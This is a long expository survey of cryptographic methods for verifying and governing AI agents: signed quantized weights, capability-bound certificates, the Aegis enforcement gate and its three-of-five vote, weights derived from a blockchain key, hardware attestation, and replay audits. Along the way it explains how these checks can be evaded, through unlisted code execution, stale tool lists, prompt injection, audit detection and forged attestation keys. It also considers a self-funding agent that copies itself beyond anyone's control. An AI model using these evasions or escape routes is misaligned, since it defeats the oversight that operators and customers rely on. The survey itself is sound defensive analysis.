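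People sometimes run a different file from the one the developer signed. Users who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and the copy often comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, the largest site for open models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the copies byte for byte from the original weights.

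This result was almost inevitable, because the file format has no field for the software environment that produced the copy. Liu and Tsai therefore also tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. They could not reproduce any of the target 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each group of weights, seven of eight files came out identical on one common type of processor. So the copies are often reproducible in principle, but their makers haven't written down how.

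A signature on a quantized copy identifies its maker, but a maker who planted a backdoor during the conversion could sign it too. Liu and Tsai want the maker to sign a list of everything that went into the copy, including the hash of the original weights, so that anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

A smaller objection is that hashing the largest models takes time. At 2 gigabytes per second, a terabyte of weights takes more than eight minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors at every stage of a model's life is impractical, and proposes using the graphics chips that run the model. The delay hardly matters to a developer who signs each release once, but it matters more to an operator that starts new copies of a model all day and wants to check each one. OMS reduces the wait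 by hashing files, or parts of very large files, in parallel.

### Certificates that cover an agent's tools

A signed folder describes an agent as its developer released it, but agents can gain tools while they run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside services. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that existing security systems do not detect these additions. For example, a company may give an agent a login because the agent can only write code. If someone later adds a payment tool, the login still works because the agent's name and key have not changed. Zhou calls this "silent capability escalation".

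Zhou's remedy is a capability-bound certificate, which extends the type of certificate that websites use to prove their identity. A person, an organization or another agent issues it, and it has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's identifier and that of whoever certified it |
| Public key | The key that others use to check the agent's signatures |
| Model | The provider, name and version of the model |
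| Tools | The name, version, hash and permissions of each tool |
| Limits | The most sensitive class of credential the agent may use, how many levels of sub-agents may exist below it, which models it may run and how many requests it may make |
| Reproducibility | How closely a repeated run should match the original |
| Validity | Start and end dates |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over the certificate |

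The tool list is reduced to one hash:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(name_i, version_i, h_i, P_i)}))

Here h_i is the hash of tool i and P_i is its set of permissions. While the agent runs, the verifier computes the same hash over the agent's current tools, giving H(t) at time t. The agent may use its credentials only if H(t) = H_cert. Adding a tool, removing one, changing a tool's version or widening its permissions changes the hash, so the agent loses access.

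When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the password to a database, the verifier runs a check in four phases and refuses at the first failure:

1. It traces the certificate back through its issuers to a trusted root, checking every signature and making sure that no agent has wider limits than its issuer.
2. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certificate.
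3. It checks that the agent's limits allow a credential this sensitive.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

In Zhou's example, an agent has a certificate for two tools, one that generates code and one that runs unit tests, and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The hash now covers three tools, so the second phase fails. The agent loses the use of all its credentials, including any it needs for the coding work it was already doing. It can use them again only after a person or organization approves the browser and issues a new certificate.

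Cutting off all access is reasonable because a browser exposes the agent to text written by strangers, some of whom will try to give it instructions. An agent that reads such text and also holds the password to a company's code is more dangerous than one that does either alone. Whoever approved the original two tools never considered combining them with a browser.

The example also shows how an agent could get around the rule. An agent that can run code, as many coding agents can from the start, may not need a browser. It can write a few lines of code to fetch a web page, and its tool list would stay the same. Zhou accepts that for such tools the certificate records that the agent can execute code, but not what code it will execute, and recommends running the code in a restricted environment or monitoring it as it runs.

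The verifier also needs an accurate tool list, which Zhou's algorithm takes as an input. If an intruder controls the agent's machine and submits the old list of two tools, the hash will match. Zhou's prototype reduces this risk by routing tool calls through a separate program that can observe them, but this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the tool.

Zhou estimates that a typical agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Computers can do this in a fraction of a second, but a person who must approve ten changes a week will probably start approving them unread. Zhou suggests certificates that renew themselves and wildcards that accept, for example, any 2.x version of a search tool. Both would save work by relaxing the rule. If the maker of the search tool released a malicious version 2.7, an agent with such a wildcard might keep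 its access.

The certificate's omissions matter more for an agent's values. It has no field for a system prompt or a values statement, and it identifies the model by name and version without hashing the weights. Zhou deliberately leaves out memories and preferences, arguing that tools change rarely and determine which actions are possible, while everything the agent reads during its work determines which actions it chooses. A certificate of this kind would have remained valid after the employee told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. An operator could fix part of this by adding the prompt's hash to the list, so that a new prompt would void access just as a new tool does.

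*InterSAGE* (2026), a later proposal for agents that interact across the internet, gives each skill and tool a separate signed credential instead of covering them all with one hash. Each credential names the agent it belongs to, so another agent can't copy and present it. Trust in an outside tool depends on the company that operates the service. The permissions a tool requires must fall within the limits on the agent's certificate.

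### Speed and attack tests

Zhou built a working version and measured it on an Apple M2 computer. Verifying a typical chain of certificates took 97 microseconds, about the time needed to check three signatures. Hashing a list of tools took 5 microseconds for ten tools and 52 for a hundred. A more elaborate version lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid without revealing the whole tool list, which a company may want to keep from its competitors. Verification in that version took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long.

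The figure of less than 0.02% comes from a research assistant made up of five agents that used Claude models. Each run took about 60 seconds and included seven tool calls. The security checks and log entries added about 10 milliseconds in total, 91% of which was spent writing the log. This overhead looks very small because the language model took up nearly all of the 60 seconds. Measured against a single tool call, which takes between 50 and 500 milliseconds, Zhou's overhead is between 0.1% and 1.2%, which is still clearly too low to be a good reason to reject the scheme.

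Zhou then staged seven attacks on the research assistant:

- an agent used a tool that wasn't on its list
- an agent ran Claude Haiku 4.5 although its certificate named Claude Sonnet 4
- an agent worked without a valid chain of certificates
- someone edited the log
- someone replaced a tool's code while keeping its name
- an agent created more levels of sub-agents than its limits allowed
- an agent returned output from an attacker instead of its declared model

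The system detected all seven attacks. The certificates and the log were enough to detect six, but detecting the seventh required running the model again on the same input. Zhou also assessed three alternatives: no protection, the widely used login standard OAuth, and ordinary activity logs in the OpenTelemetry format. None detected any of the attacks. In 90 runs without an attack, the system raised no false alarms.

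These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the tests were narrow. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, and none of the seven attackers seems to have known about the checks and tried to get around them, for example by submitting an old tool list. Nine further attacks were automated tests of individual parts of the program. Zhou says these show that the algorithms are correct, but not that they would resist real attackers. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence about daily use, where legitimate tool updates would void access unless someone had approved them first.

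The system doesn't stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. An injected agent has the same tools, model and certificate as before, so it would still pass the four-phase check. Zhou examined records of such attacks on an NVIDIA research assistant, where every attempt against the unprotected assistant had succeeded. A hash-linked log would let investigators find the step at which the malicious text entered, but only after the attack.

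### Tools whose code nobody outside can see

Zhou's certificate includes a hash of a tool's source code if that code is public. If the tool is closed-source, the certificate can include only a hash of its public description, which gives its name, version, and input and output formats. The provider can then rewrite all of the tool's code without changing the hash.

A purchasing assistant might use an outside service to compare suppliers. The service could start to favour suppliers that pay it a commission, or keep copies of the company's orders. The assistant's certificate would remain valid as long as the service's name, version number and input format stayed the same. Zhou suggests that repeating old requests and comparing the answers could reveal the change. This might work for a tool that should always give the same answer, but prices change every day, so a different ranking of suppliers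 would be weak evidence that the service had changed.

Open source code is less helpful than it appears when the tool runs on someone else's server, because that server may not be running the published version. Only tools that run on the operator's own machines avoid this problem.

### Signing among deployed agents

Few deployed agents sign anything that outsiders can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests to websites. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't cover the agent's prompt, tools or model, so OpenAI could change all of them without invalidating it. The index relied on public information and correspondence with the companies, so it would have missed a company that signs configurations for its own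 use.

The index also suggests why model signing matters less to these agents' customers than to people who download open models. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive the weights, so they have no model file to hash. They could check a signature on a prompt or a tool list if they had it, but 23 of the 30 products are fully closed.

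Many organizations haven't taken the earlier step of giving each agent an identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, a signed log entry shows that one of them acted but not which one. The paper also points out that model cards, in which developers describe their models, provide no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches its description.

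Agents can identify themselves to one another with an agent card, a short file that describes who they are and what they can do. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (August 2026) described software that verifies an agent's identity before trusting its card. Red Hat is now working on a way to check whether the card came from a trustworthy builder.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some operators to keep logs. Article 12 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in judging whether people qualify for credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring after the system is in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organizations that use the systems must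 keep any logs they control for at least six months. A purchasing assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

A hash of an agent's tool list could show when someone gave a hiring agent a new tool. But Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or linked records, and an operator could probably meet its wording with a text file that its own staff can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use or performance. That covers intruders but not an operator that rewrites its own log, because the operator isn't a third party. Zhou notes that the EU has not issued implementing rules specific to agents.

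The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, so the original dates may no longer apply.

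## The view that values should be sealed at creation and enforced

Signed manifests and linked logs do not stop an agent from breaking its rules, and even a perfect log shows a fraudulent payment only after the money has gone. Some engineers therefore want to seal the values statement when the agent is created and route the agent's actions on the outside world through a program that blocks whatever the statement forbids.

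Operating systems have long worked this way when deciding which programs may open which files. The component that decides, called a reference monitor, must check every request, be impossible to bypass, resist tampering and be simple enough to test. Agents are a harder case because a rule about emails may depend on the email's content, while a rule about files needs only a name and a permission.

Mazzocchetti (2026) argues for this approach in *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* and describes Aegis, a system developed by SPQR Technologies, the company Mazzocchetti founded. Mazzocchetti's reasons are that agents act faster than people can supervise them, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that training and ordinary filters only make bad behaviour less likely. Aegis instead makes compliance a condition of acting. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous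 AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar system, AgentBound, in which the agent's owner signs each version of a constitution and a checkpoint outside the model enforces it.

### How Aegis works

When the agent starts, Aegis checks the identity of the hardware together with the signed values statement and the public key of the authority that founded the agent. If they don't match what was sealed at creation, the agent does not run. The check should fail if an intruder swaps the values statement or copies the agent to another machine. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simpler check that compares hashes at the start of each task.

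Once the agent is running, it can only propose actions. For each proposed action, Aegis follows this rule:

1. A checker compares the action with the values statement and sets v = 1 if it complies.
2. Aegis estimates u, the uncertainty of that judgement.
3. If v = 1 and u is below a fixed limit α, a gate releases the action and adds an entry to a hash-linked log.
4. Otherwise the gate locks the agent down, issues a signed shutdown certificate and seals the log.

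The gate covers text, tool calls, network traffic and file writes. Each log entry includes the hash of the values statement, the action, the checker's verdict and a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor can use such a proof to verify that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the data behind it. A company could show that the checker approved an action without disclosing its model.

Mazzocchetti writes that such a proof shows the agent "could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to". This claim is too strong, because the proof can show only that the checker ran and returned a pass. The proof would still be valid if the checker had mistaken a fraudulent invoice for a genuine one.

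Three of five validators must approve any amendment to the values statement. The validators are software agents, each with its own copy of the enforcement program, and their membership rotates every 10,000 decisions. After a successful vote, Aegis publishes the new hash and repeats the sealing. Mazzocchetti is inconsistent here, because a table in the paper lists the values statement among the parts that can never change. The detailed amendment procedure suggests that "immutable" means that nobody can change the text secretly.

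### What the tests show

In the first test, Mazzocchetti altered the stored hash of the values statement while the agent was running. Over 100 trials, verification took a median of 238 milliseconds, which is quick enough for most purposes, and the failed check triggered a shutdown.

But the test changed the value that the checker is designed to compare. An intruder who can overwrite a hash in memory might instead overwrite the checker so that it passes everything, or the gate so that it ignores the checker. Mazzocchetti assumes that adversaries can reach the machine's memory and files, but doesn't report testing either attack. The paper lists hardware-rooted attestation only as future work. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes an architecture that roots enforcement in hardware from the start.

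The second test compared an agent under Aegis with an ungoverned one on matched tasks. The figures are averages over five runs, except the delay, which is a median.

| Measure | Governed agent | Ungoverned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which published behaviour stayed within policy | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| Episodes in which the gate blocked publication | 12.3% | 0% |
| Episodes needed to recover after a disturbance | 2.3 | 7.1 |
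| Extra delay before publication | 9.4 ms | none |

The ungoverned agent had no guardrails, so almost any filter would have improved on it. A larger problem is that blocking alone can't account for the improvement. Violations fell from 34.3% of episodes to 1.8%, a drop of 32.5 percentage points, but the gate blocked only 12.3%. Even if every block prevented a violation, about 20 points of the drop would remain unexplained.

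The most likely explanation is that the two agents were different to begin with. The governed one was Civitas, SPQR's own system, and the other was what Mazzocchetti calls a "stateless LLM style agent". Civitas may also have proposed fewer forbidden actions after earlier refusals, which would be a real benefit of Aegis, but the paper doesn't report what each agent proposed. Running Civitas with and without the gate would have separated these effects.

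The 98.2% is puzzling too. A gate that releases only compliant actions should score 100% if its own checker does the scoring. Perhaps someone else judged the results and found violations the checker had missed. If so, roughly one published action in 56 broke the policy, and this would be the most useful number in the paper, because it would estimate how often the checker lets violations through. Otherwise the 98.2% must measure something else. Mazzocchetti doesn't say who judged the results or how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

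The test also used a different rule from the published one. Under the published rule, any refusal shuts the agent down, so with refusals in 12.3% of episodes, an agent would last about eight episodes on average. The test allowed Aegis to veto or defer an action and carry on, which is more practical.

Outsiders can't resolve these questions by rerunning the tests, because SPQR hasn't released the full code. Mazzocchetti acknowledges that all the results come from internal testing and calls for independent replication.

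### Comparing a gate with ordinary permissions

In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison that the Aegis tests lack. They built a similar gate outside the agent and added its protections in stages. Each test used 2,000 artificial requests, a little over half of them attacks, and they repeated the test on ten sets of requests.

| Protections in place | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
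|---|---|---|
| Permissions based on the user's role | 70.5% | 0% |
| The same, and users can reach only their own organization's data | 74.3% | 0% |
| The same, and policy rules with a risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| The same, and checks of signatures and attestation | 77.5% | 4.3% |

The policy gate stopped a little over two percentage points more attacks than well-configured permissions did, and it refused about one legitimate request in 23. The signature and attestation checks added less than one point, but they stopped attacks that no rule about roles or tools could have caught, in which a legitimate-looking request carried a forged credential or one taken from another request.

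A stricter gate stops more attacks but also refuses more legitimate requests. When Ali and colleagues lowered the acceptable risk score from 75 to 25 on one set of requests, the gate stopped 99.9% of attacks but refused 90% of legitimate requests. A figure such as Aegis's 98.2% is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many harmless actions the system blocked.

The gate did worst against attacks that use permitted tools on permitted data. In the same set, 58% of attempts to poison the agent's memory succeeded with every protection switched on, as did 47% of prompt injections. Ali and colleagues also tried a simpler gate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. It blocked 88.9% of the harmful goals they could test and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. One attack it missed sent a phishing link to a real colleague on Slack. The gate checked the recipient,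 who was legitimate, but not the message.

These percentages are weak evidence of attack rates in practice, because the researchers wrote both the artificial attacks and the rules, and used no live model. Their gate also checks only a request's attributes, such as the user's role and the tool. A checker that reads the content, as Aegis's apparently does, might catch more, but it would have to judge language reliably, and a mistaken judgement would still get a valid proof.

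### Three votes out of five

Aegis relies on its validators to prevent any one person or program from changing the agent's values. Mazzocchetti says that the vote remains safe with up to f = ⌊(N − 1)/3⌋ faulty validators, where N is the total number of validators and the brackets mean rounding down. With five validators, one can be faulty. A faulty validator may behave in any way, including sending false messages, or different messages to different validators.

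Three votes out of five aren't enough to support this claim. Suppose the validators are A, B, C, D and E, and C is faulty. A, B and C approve an amendment that lets the purchasing assistant spend $1,000 without asking. C, D and E approve one that lowers the limit to $100. Because C signed both, each amendment has three valid signatures, even though each honest validator approved only one. Two copies of the agent could then run under different rules that both appear authorized.

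*The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* describes the general problem: two voting groups may overlap only in faulty members. Two groups of q validators out of n share at least 2q − n members, and this number has to be greater than f so that at least one shared member is honest. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, give the usual rule for the size of a group:

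q = ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉

These brackets mean rounding up. With five validators and one faulty, (5 + 1 + 1)/2 = 3.5, so an amendment needs four votes. Any two groups of four share at least three validators. At least two of those are honest and would refuse to approve conflicting amendments. The four honest validators can still pass an amendment if the faulty one refuses to vote. Three votes would be the correct threshold for a panel of four.

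Aegis may have another safeguard, because the founding authority reseals the values statement after a vote and could refuse to seal a second, conflicting amendment. But the agent's safety would then depend on whoever holds the authority's single key, which the vote was supposed to prevent.

A vote can be unsound even when the number is right. In *Correctness Analysis of Istanbul Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Saltini and Hyland-Wood (2019) examined a voting protocol that one company alone had deployed on about 470 blockchains, which are linked logs that many computers maintain together. They showed that a faulty validator could send a valid signature to one honest validator and malformed signatures to the others. The one with the valid signature would accept a block of records as final, while the others would finalize a different block in the same position. Mazzocchetti doesn't set out the messages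 that Aegis's validators exchange, so nobody can check the vote for a flaw like this.

If SPQR raised the threshold to four, a program that applied the new rule to old amendments would reject those with three signatures, even though they were valid when they passed. Gnan and colleagues solve this in their own system by tying each approval to the voting rules in force at the time. Aegis needs something similar anyway, because its validators rotate.

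This arithmetic assumes that most validators don't fail together. Five copies of the same model might all accept the same misleading argument, in which case requiring four or even five votes would add little.

### What the seal leaves open

Aegis lets the validators approve changes to the model's weights while the values statement stays sealed. After such a change, the statement's hash would still match, but the agent might attempt quite different actions, and only the gate would stop it. The validators can also change "operational thresholds". If these include α, the limit on uncertainty, the validators could make the gate more permissive without amending the statement.

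Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes a system in which a customer can make the platform's default risk settings stricter but never looser. This would stop a customer from gradually weakening the defaults, though the platform can still set poor ones. Quadri considers Aegis's proofs stronger evidence than KYA's log, which only holders of a secret key can verify. He chose the log because its keys are simpler to manage.

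A program also has to be able to apply the sealed text. Mazzocchetti concedes that turning disputed or context-dependent norms into machine-readable rules is difficult and may introduce bias or oversimplify the norms. A program can easily check "Never spend more than $500 without approval," but somebody has to decide what "Treat small suppliers fairly" means before a gate can enforce it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) expresses ethical requirements as explicit rules that steer a system while it runs. This makes the requirements enforceable, but only to the extent that the people who wrote the rules foresaw the situation.

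Even the $500 rule has a gap, because an assistant could split a $2,000 order into five $400 orders that each comply. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that prompts and access restrictions can't enforce rules that depend on earlier steps, so a program has to check those rules against the agent's history as the agent works. Aegis's published rule applies to one action at a time, so its checker would need a record of past purchases to detect the split.

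Mazzocchetti also accepts that validators might collude, an institution might capture the process, and the amendment rules might be badly designed. People still have to write the first values statement and decide what counts as evidence of a breach. Replacing the software validators with people doesn't solve the problem. *AgentCity* (2026) gives the final say over its agents to a team of human adjudicators and sets rules for selecting and rotating them, but acknowledges that no outside body reviews their decisions.

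### An agent whose weights come from its key

Aegis runs its gate on a machine that the operator may control. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) moves the check to a public blockchain, where many other computers apply the rules. Suzuki built a small agent on the test network of the Solana blockchain. The design is meant to fix the agent's identity and contains no values statement.

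The agent is a neural network with only 416 weights. Nobody trained them. A standard function, HKDF, computes them from the agent's private key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here W is the weights, sk is the private key, and tag is a fixed label. HKDF expands a short secret into a longer string of random-looking bits, and the same key always gives the same weights. When the agent is created, its host computer publishes the public key, a hash of the weights and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same private key.

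At every later step, the host has to prove that it ran the network with weights matching the registered hash, starting from the state recorded at the previous step. The agent's key also has to sign the new state. If either check fails, the blockchain rejects the step.

Suzuki tested this by substituting different weights, and the blockchain rejected the update. In another test, two valid updates both listed the same earlier state as their predecessor. The blockchain accepted the first and rejected the second. The main run lasted 2.36 days and 166 steps without a rejection.

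The test with two updates suggests a remedy for the conflicting amendments in Aegis. If every amendment had to name the version it replaced, and a public blockchain ordered the amendments, only one of the two spending limits could take effect. The agent's safety would then depend on the blockchain's much larger set of validators.

The blockchain can reject the record of a step, but it can't stop the host from running other weights privately. If an agent acts only through the blockchain, for example by spending money held there, the rejection also prevents the action. A purchasing assistant that sends emails could keep operating unless the recipients checked the ledger before acting on its messages.

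The host also keeps the private key. Anyone who copies the key can act as the agent, and the design has no way to recover the identity afterwards. Suzuki acknowledges limits to what the blockchain enforces, writing that cryptographic identity "certifies provenance, not benignity".

The method doesn't suit language models, whose weights have to come from training. Suzuki added a way to replace the weights, using the private key, a counter and a value the key's holder chooses. But this produces another set of random weights and teaches the agent nothing. The holder could also try many values and keep the weights that produce the behavior they want. For agents built on language models, Suzuki suggests signing the sequence of prompts and memories instead.

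Proving each step took about 39 seconds on a graphics processor, for a network hundreds of millions of times smaller than a large language model. Suzuki expects the time to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of computation once the network is large enough. Aegis's 9.4 milliseconds therefore seems surprisingly short, since it is supposed to include generating and verifying a proof. The two systems use different proof methods, so their times aren't directly comparable. Still, if Aegis's checker is a language model, its proofs almost certainly don't cover the model's whole computation. They probably cover something small, such as a comparison of hashes or a short list of fixed rules.

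In August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the blockchain programs that check the agent. The operator can still stop the agent by turning off the host, and the agent halts if its account runs low. Suzuki warns that later versions might remove these controls. If an agent earned its own money, kept its key where no operator could reach it and created copies of itself, there might be no single person who could stop it. Suzuki therefore wants a way to pause such an agent by vote to be in place before anyone lets agents both earn money and reproduce.

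## The view that the operator must prove what is running

A customer who has checked every signature on an agent's manifest knows which weights and prompt the developer approved. But when the customer sends the agent a request over the internet, only text comes back, and nothing in it shows that those weights and that prompt produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that would save a provider money: a smaller model at busy times, weights rounded to fewer bits, a cheaper system prompt, less reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar request. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service could make the swap to cut its own costs, and that an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the customer.

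Some researchers therefore want operators to supply evidence about the computation itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal computational integrity, meaning assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. An operator can offer a report from the hardware, let someone rerun the request, or attach a mathematical proof. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they require and in whom the customer still has to trust.

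### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates, even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies remote attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. Applicants want to know that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules, but the agency doesn't want to publish the rules because applicants would then tailor their proposals to the model.

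The check works as follows:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the code and configuration that it loads. The result is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, or nonce.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with a trusted list, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

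The nonce stops an operator from reusing a report from when the machine was running the right software. But an operator could still attest one machine and answer from another. Bicakci prevents this by having the protected area sign each output before releasing it, in a bundle that also contains hashes of the original proposal and of the cleaned-up text that the model read.

Attestation needs the least computation of these methods, because the model runs only once and at close to its normal speed. However, Song notes that the technique ties the operator to particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

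### Changes after the measurement

A measurement covers only what the protected area contained at the start. Anything loaded later is not covered unless the measured program checks it. This matters for language models because a program often starts first and then reads the weights from a disk. The measured program should contain the expected hash of the weights and refuse to load weights that don't match. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), the company Tinfoil has a tool called Modelwrap that ties the weights to the measurement.

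A system prompt needs the same treatment. If xAI had run Grok in a protected area but let the approved program fetch its prompt from an ordinary database, the employee's edit of February 2025 would not have changed the measurement, and every attestation report would have passed. Memory notes and web pages arrive while the agent is running, so no startup measurement can include them. Zhou points out that an attested agent can also acquire new tools, so he would combine attestation with capability-bound certificates.

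An intruder can also evade the measurement by exploiting a bug in the approved program to alter the prompt or the weights in memory. The next report would still give the measurement taken at startup. Restarting the program regularly would limit how long the change lasts, but the intruder could exploit the same bug again.

### Attacks by the machine's owner

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the operator to the chip manufacturer. According to Song, everything depends on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing or power use. Researchers have attacked trusted execution environments through all of these, and also by attaching devices to the wires between a processor and its memory. The most damaging attacks recover the key that signs attestation reports. Anyone who holds that key can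 sign a report for software that never ran in a protected area, and the report will pass all the verifier's checks.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing with its H100 chip lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. That may be a reasonable exclusion for a company that rents a machine and mainly worries about remote intruders. It is much less reassuring when the suspect is the operator, who may own the building the machine is in.

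*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for a more modest standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, that would allow chips to be vulnerable to break-ins as long as a break-in left evidence. This seems right for a treaty or a regulator, but someone has to inspect the chips, and an ordinary customer can't.

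*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a later survey by the same author, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a state-level deployer.

### Public logs of software images

The verifier also needs approved values to compare the measurement with. If only the operator knows these values, a matching report shows the customer merely that the operator approves of its own software. noze quotes a description of Google's Private AI Compute in which machines must match "internal reference values". Bicakci reports that Microsoft's Azure service for confidential inference, by contrast, has a publicly verifiable attestation policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

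Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, also records the measurement of each production software image in a public, append-only log. Apple publishes the images for researchers to inspect. A customer's phone encrypts its request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it. To run a special version for one customer, Apple would have to enter that version in the public log. The log shows that a new version exists, but someone still has to study the image to find out what it does.

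Apple, Google, Microsoft and smaller companies such as Tinfoil thus offer attested inference commercially, with varying amounts of public evidence, but it is far from standard. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design in which a server receives its decryption keys only if every stage of its startup has the right measurement, but they called it "just a sketch". noze concludes that the evidence a company can usually show an auditor today is a log. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' models, even request logging is off by default.

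### Running the request again

Replay needs no special hardware. In Zhou's version, the agent's log holds a hash of each input, the random seed, the model version and a hash of the tool list. An auditor picks an entry, obtains the original input, checks it against the hash and runs the declared model again with the same seed. The sender must sign each input's hash, because otherwise a dishonest agent could invent an input to fit its output.

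The auditor then compares the two answers. Zhou's main measure is the share of positions at which they have the same character:

CharMatch = (number of positions with the same character) / (length of the longer answer)

An answer passes if this reaches a threshold θ. Replaying a request takes about as much computation as answering it, so replaying every request would double the computation. Auditors will therefore normally check a sample.

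How much can a substitute model get away with if it passes every check in the sample? Let p be the share of requests on which its answer would fail. It passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor chooses a small probability α, often 0.05, and rules out any value of p that would make so many passes less likely than that. The largest remaining value of p solves (1 − p)^n = α, which gives Zhou's bound on undetected divergence:

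ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05, the substitute might still diverge on up to about 9.5% of requests after 30 passed checks, and on up to about 1% after 300. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many checks.

Even 1% divergence is a lot for an agent that handles money, because a purchasing assistant that places 10,000 orders a year could misdirect 100 of them. A backdoor that appears on one request in a million would almost certainly go undetected, since bounding divergence at that rate would take about three million checks.

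The bound also holds only if the auditor draws the checks at random from the requests the agent receives. If the operator can recognize an audit, perhaps because the questions come from a public test set, it can use the declared model for those questions and another for all other requests. Three hundred passes would then be no evidence of which model ordinary customers get. Replaying old log entries avoids much of this problem, because the operator has already answered by the time the auditor chooses which entries to check. Replaying doesn't help if the operator can keep some requests out of the log.

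Replay also requires the auditor to have a copy of the genuine model that the operator doesn't control. If the operator has permanently replaced the model and the auditor sends the request back to the same service, both answers will come from the replacement and will match. Song observes that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full hidden context or the seed. Replay is therefore more useful to a regulator with access to the weights, or to anyone checking an open model, than to most customers.

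Auditing is also harder when agents pass work to one another. If an auditor can't replay the second agent in a chain of five, replaying the three after it shows only that they correctly processed their inputs, which may have been wrong.

### Nine models from seven providers

Replay works best when a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Zhou tested whether models do this by sending prompts from six types of task to nine models, ten times each, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Zhou set the temperature to zero, so each model should always have chosen its most likely next token. The table gives the average CharMatch between repeated answers from the same model.

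| Model | Provider | CharMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0.169 |

The most consistent model scored 5.8 times as high as the least consistent. Answers from different models had an average CharMatch of 0.114, so Kimi K2.5's answers resembled each other only slightly more than answers from different models did. The size of the study is uncertain because Zhou describes 100 prompts for each model, which would require 9,000 requests, but counts only 5,400.

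The variation comes largely from rounding. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the result of a long sum on a graphics chip depends on the order of the additions, which depends on things like how many requests the chip is processing at once. A tiny difference can tip a close choice between two tokens, and every later token may then change. CharMatch exaggerates the effect because one extra word near the beginning shifts all the characters after it.

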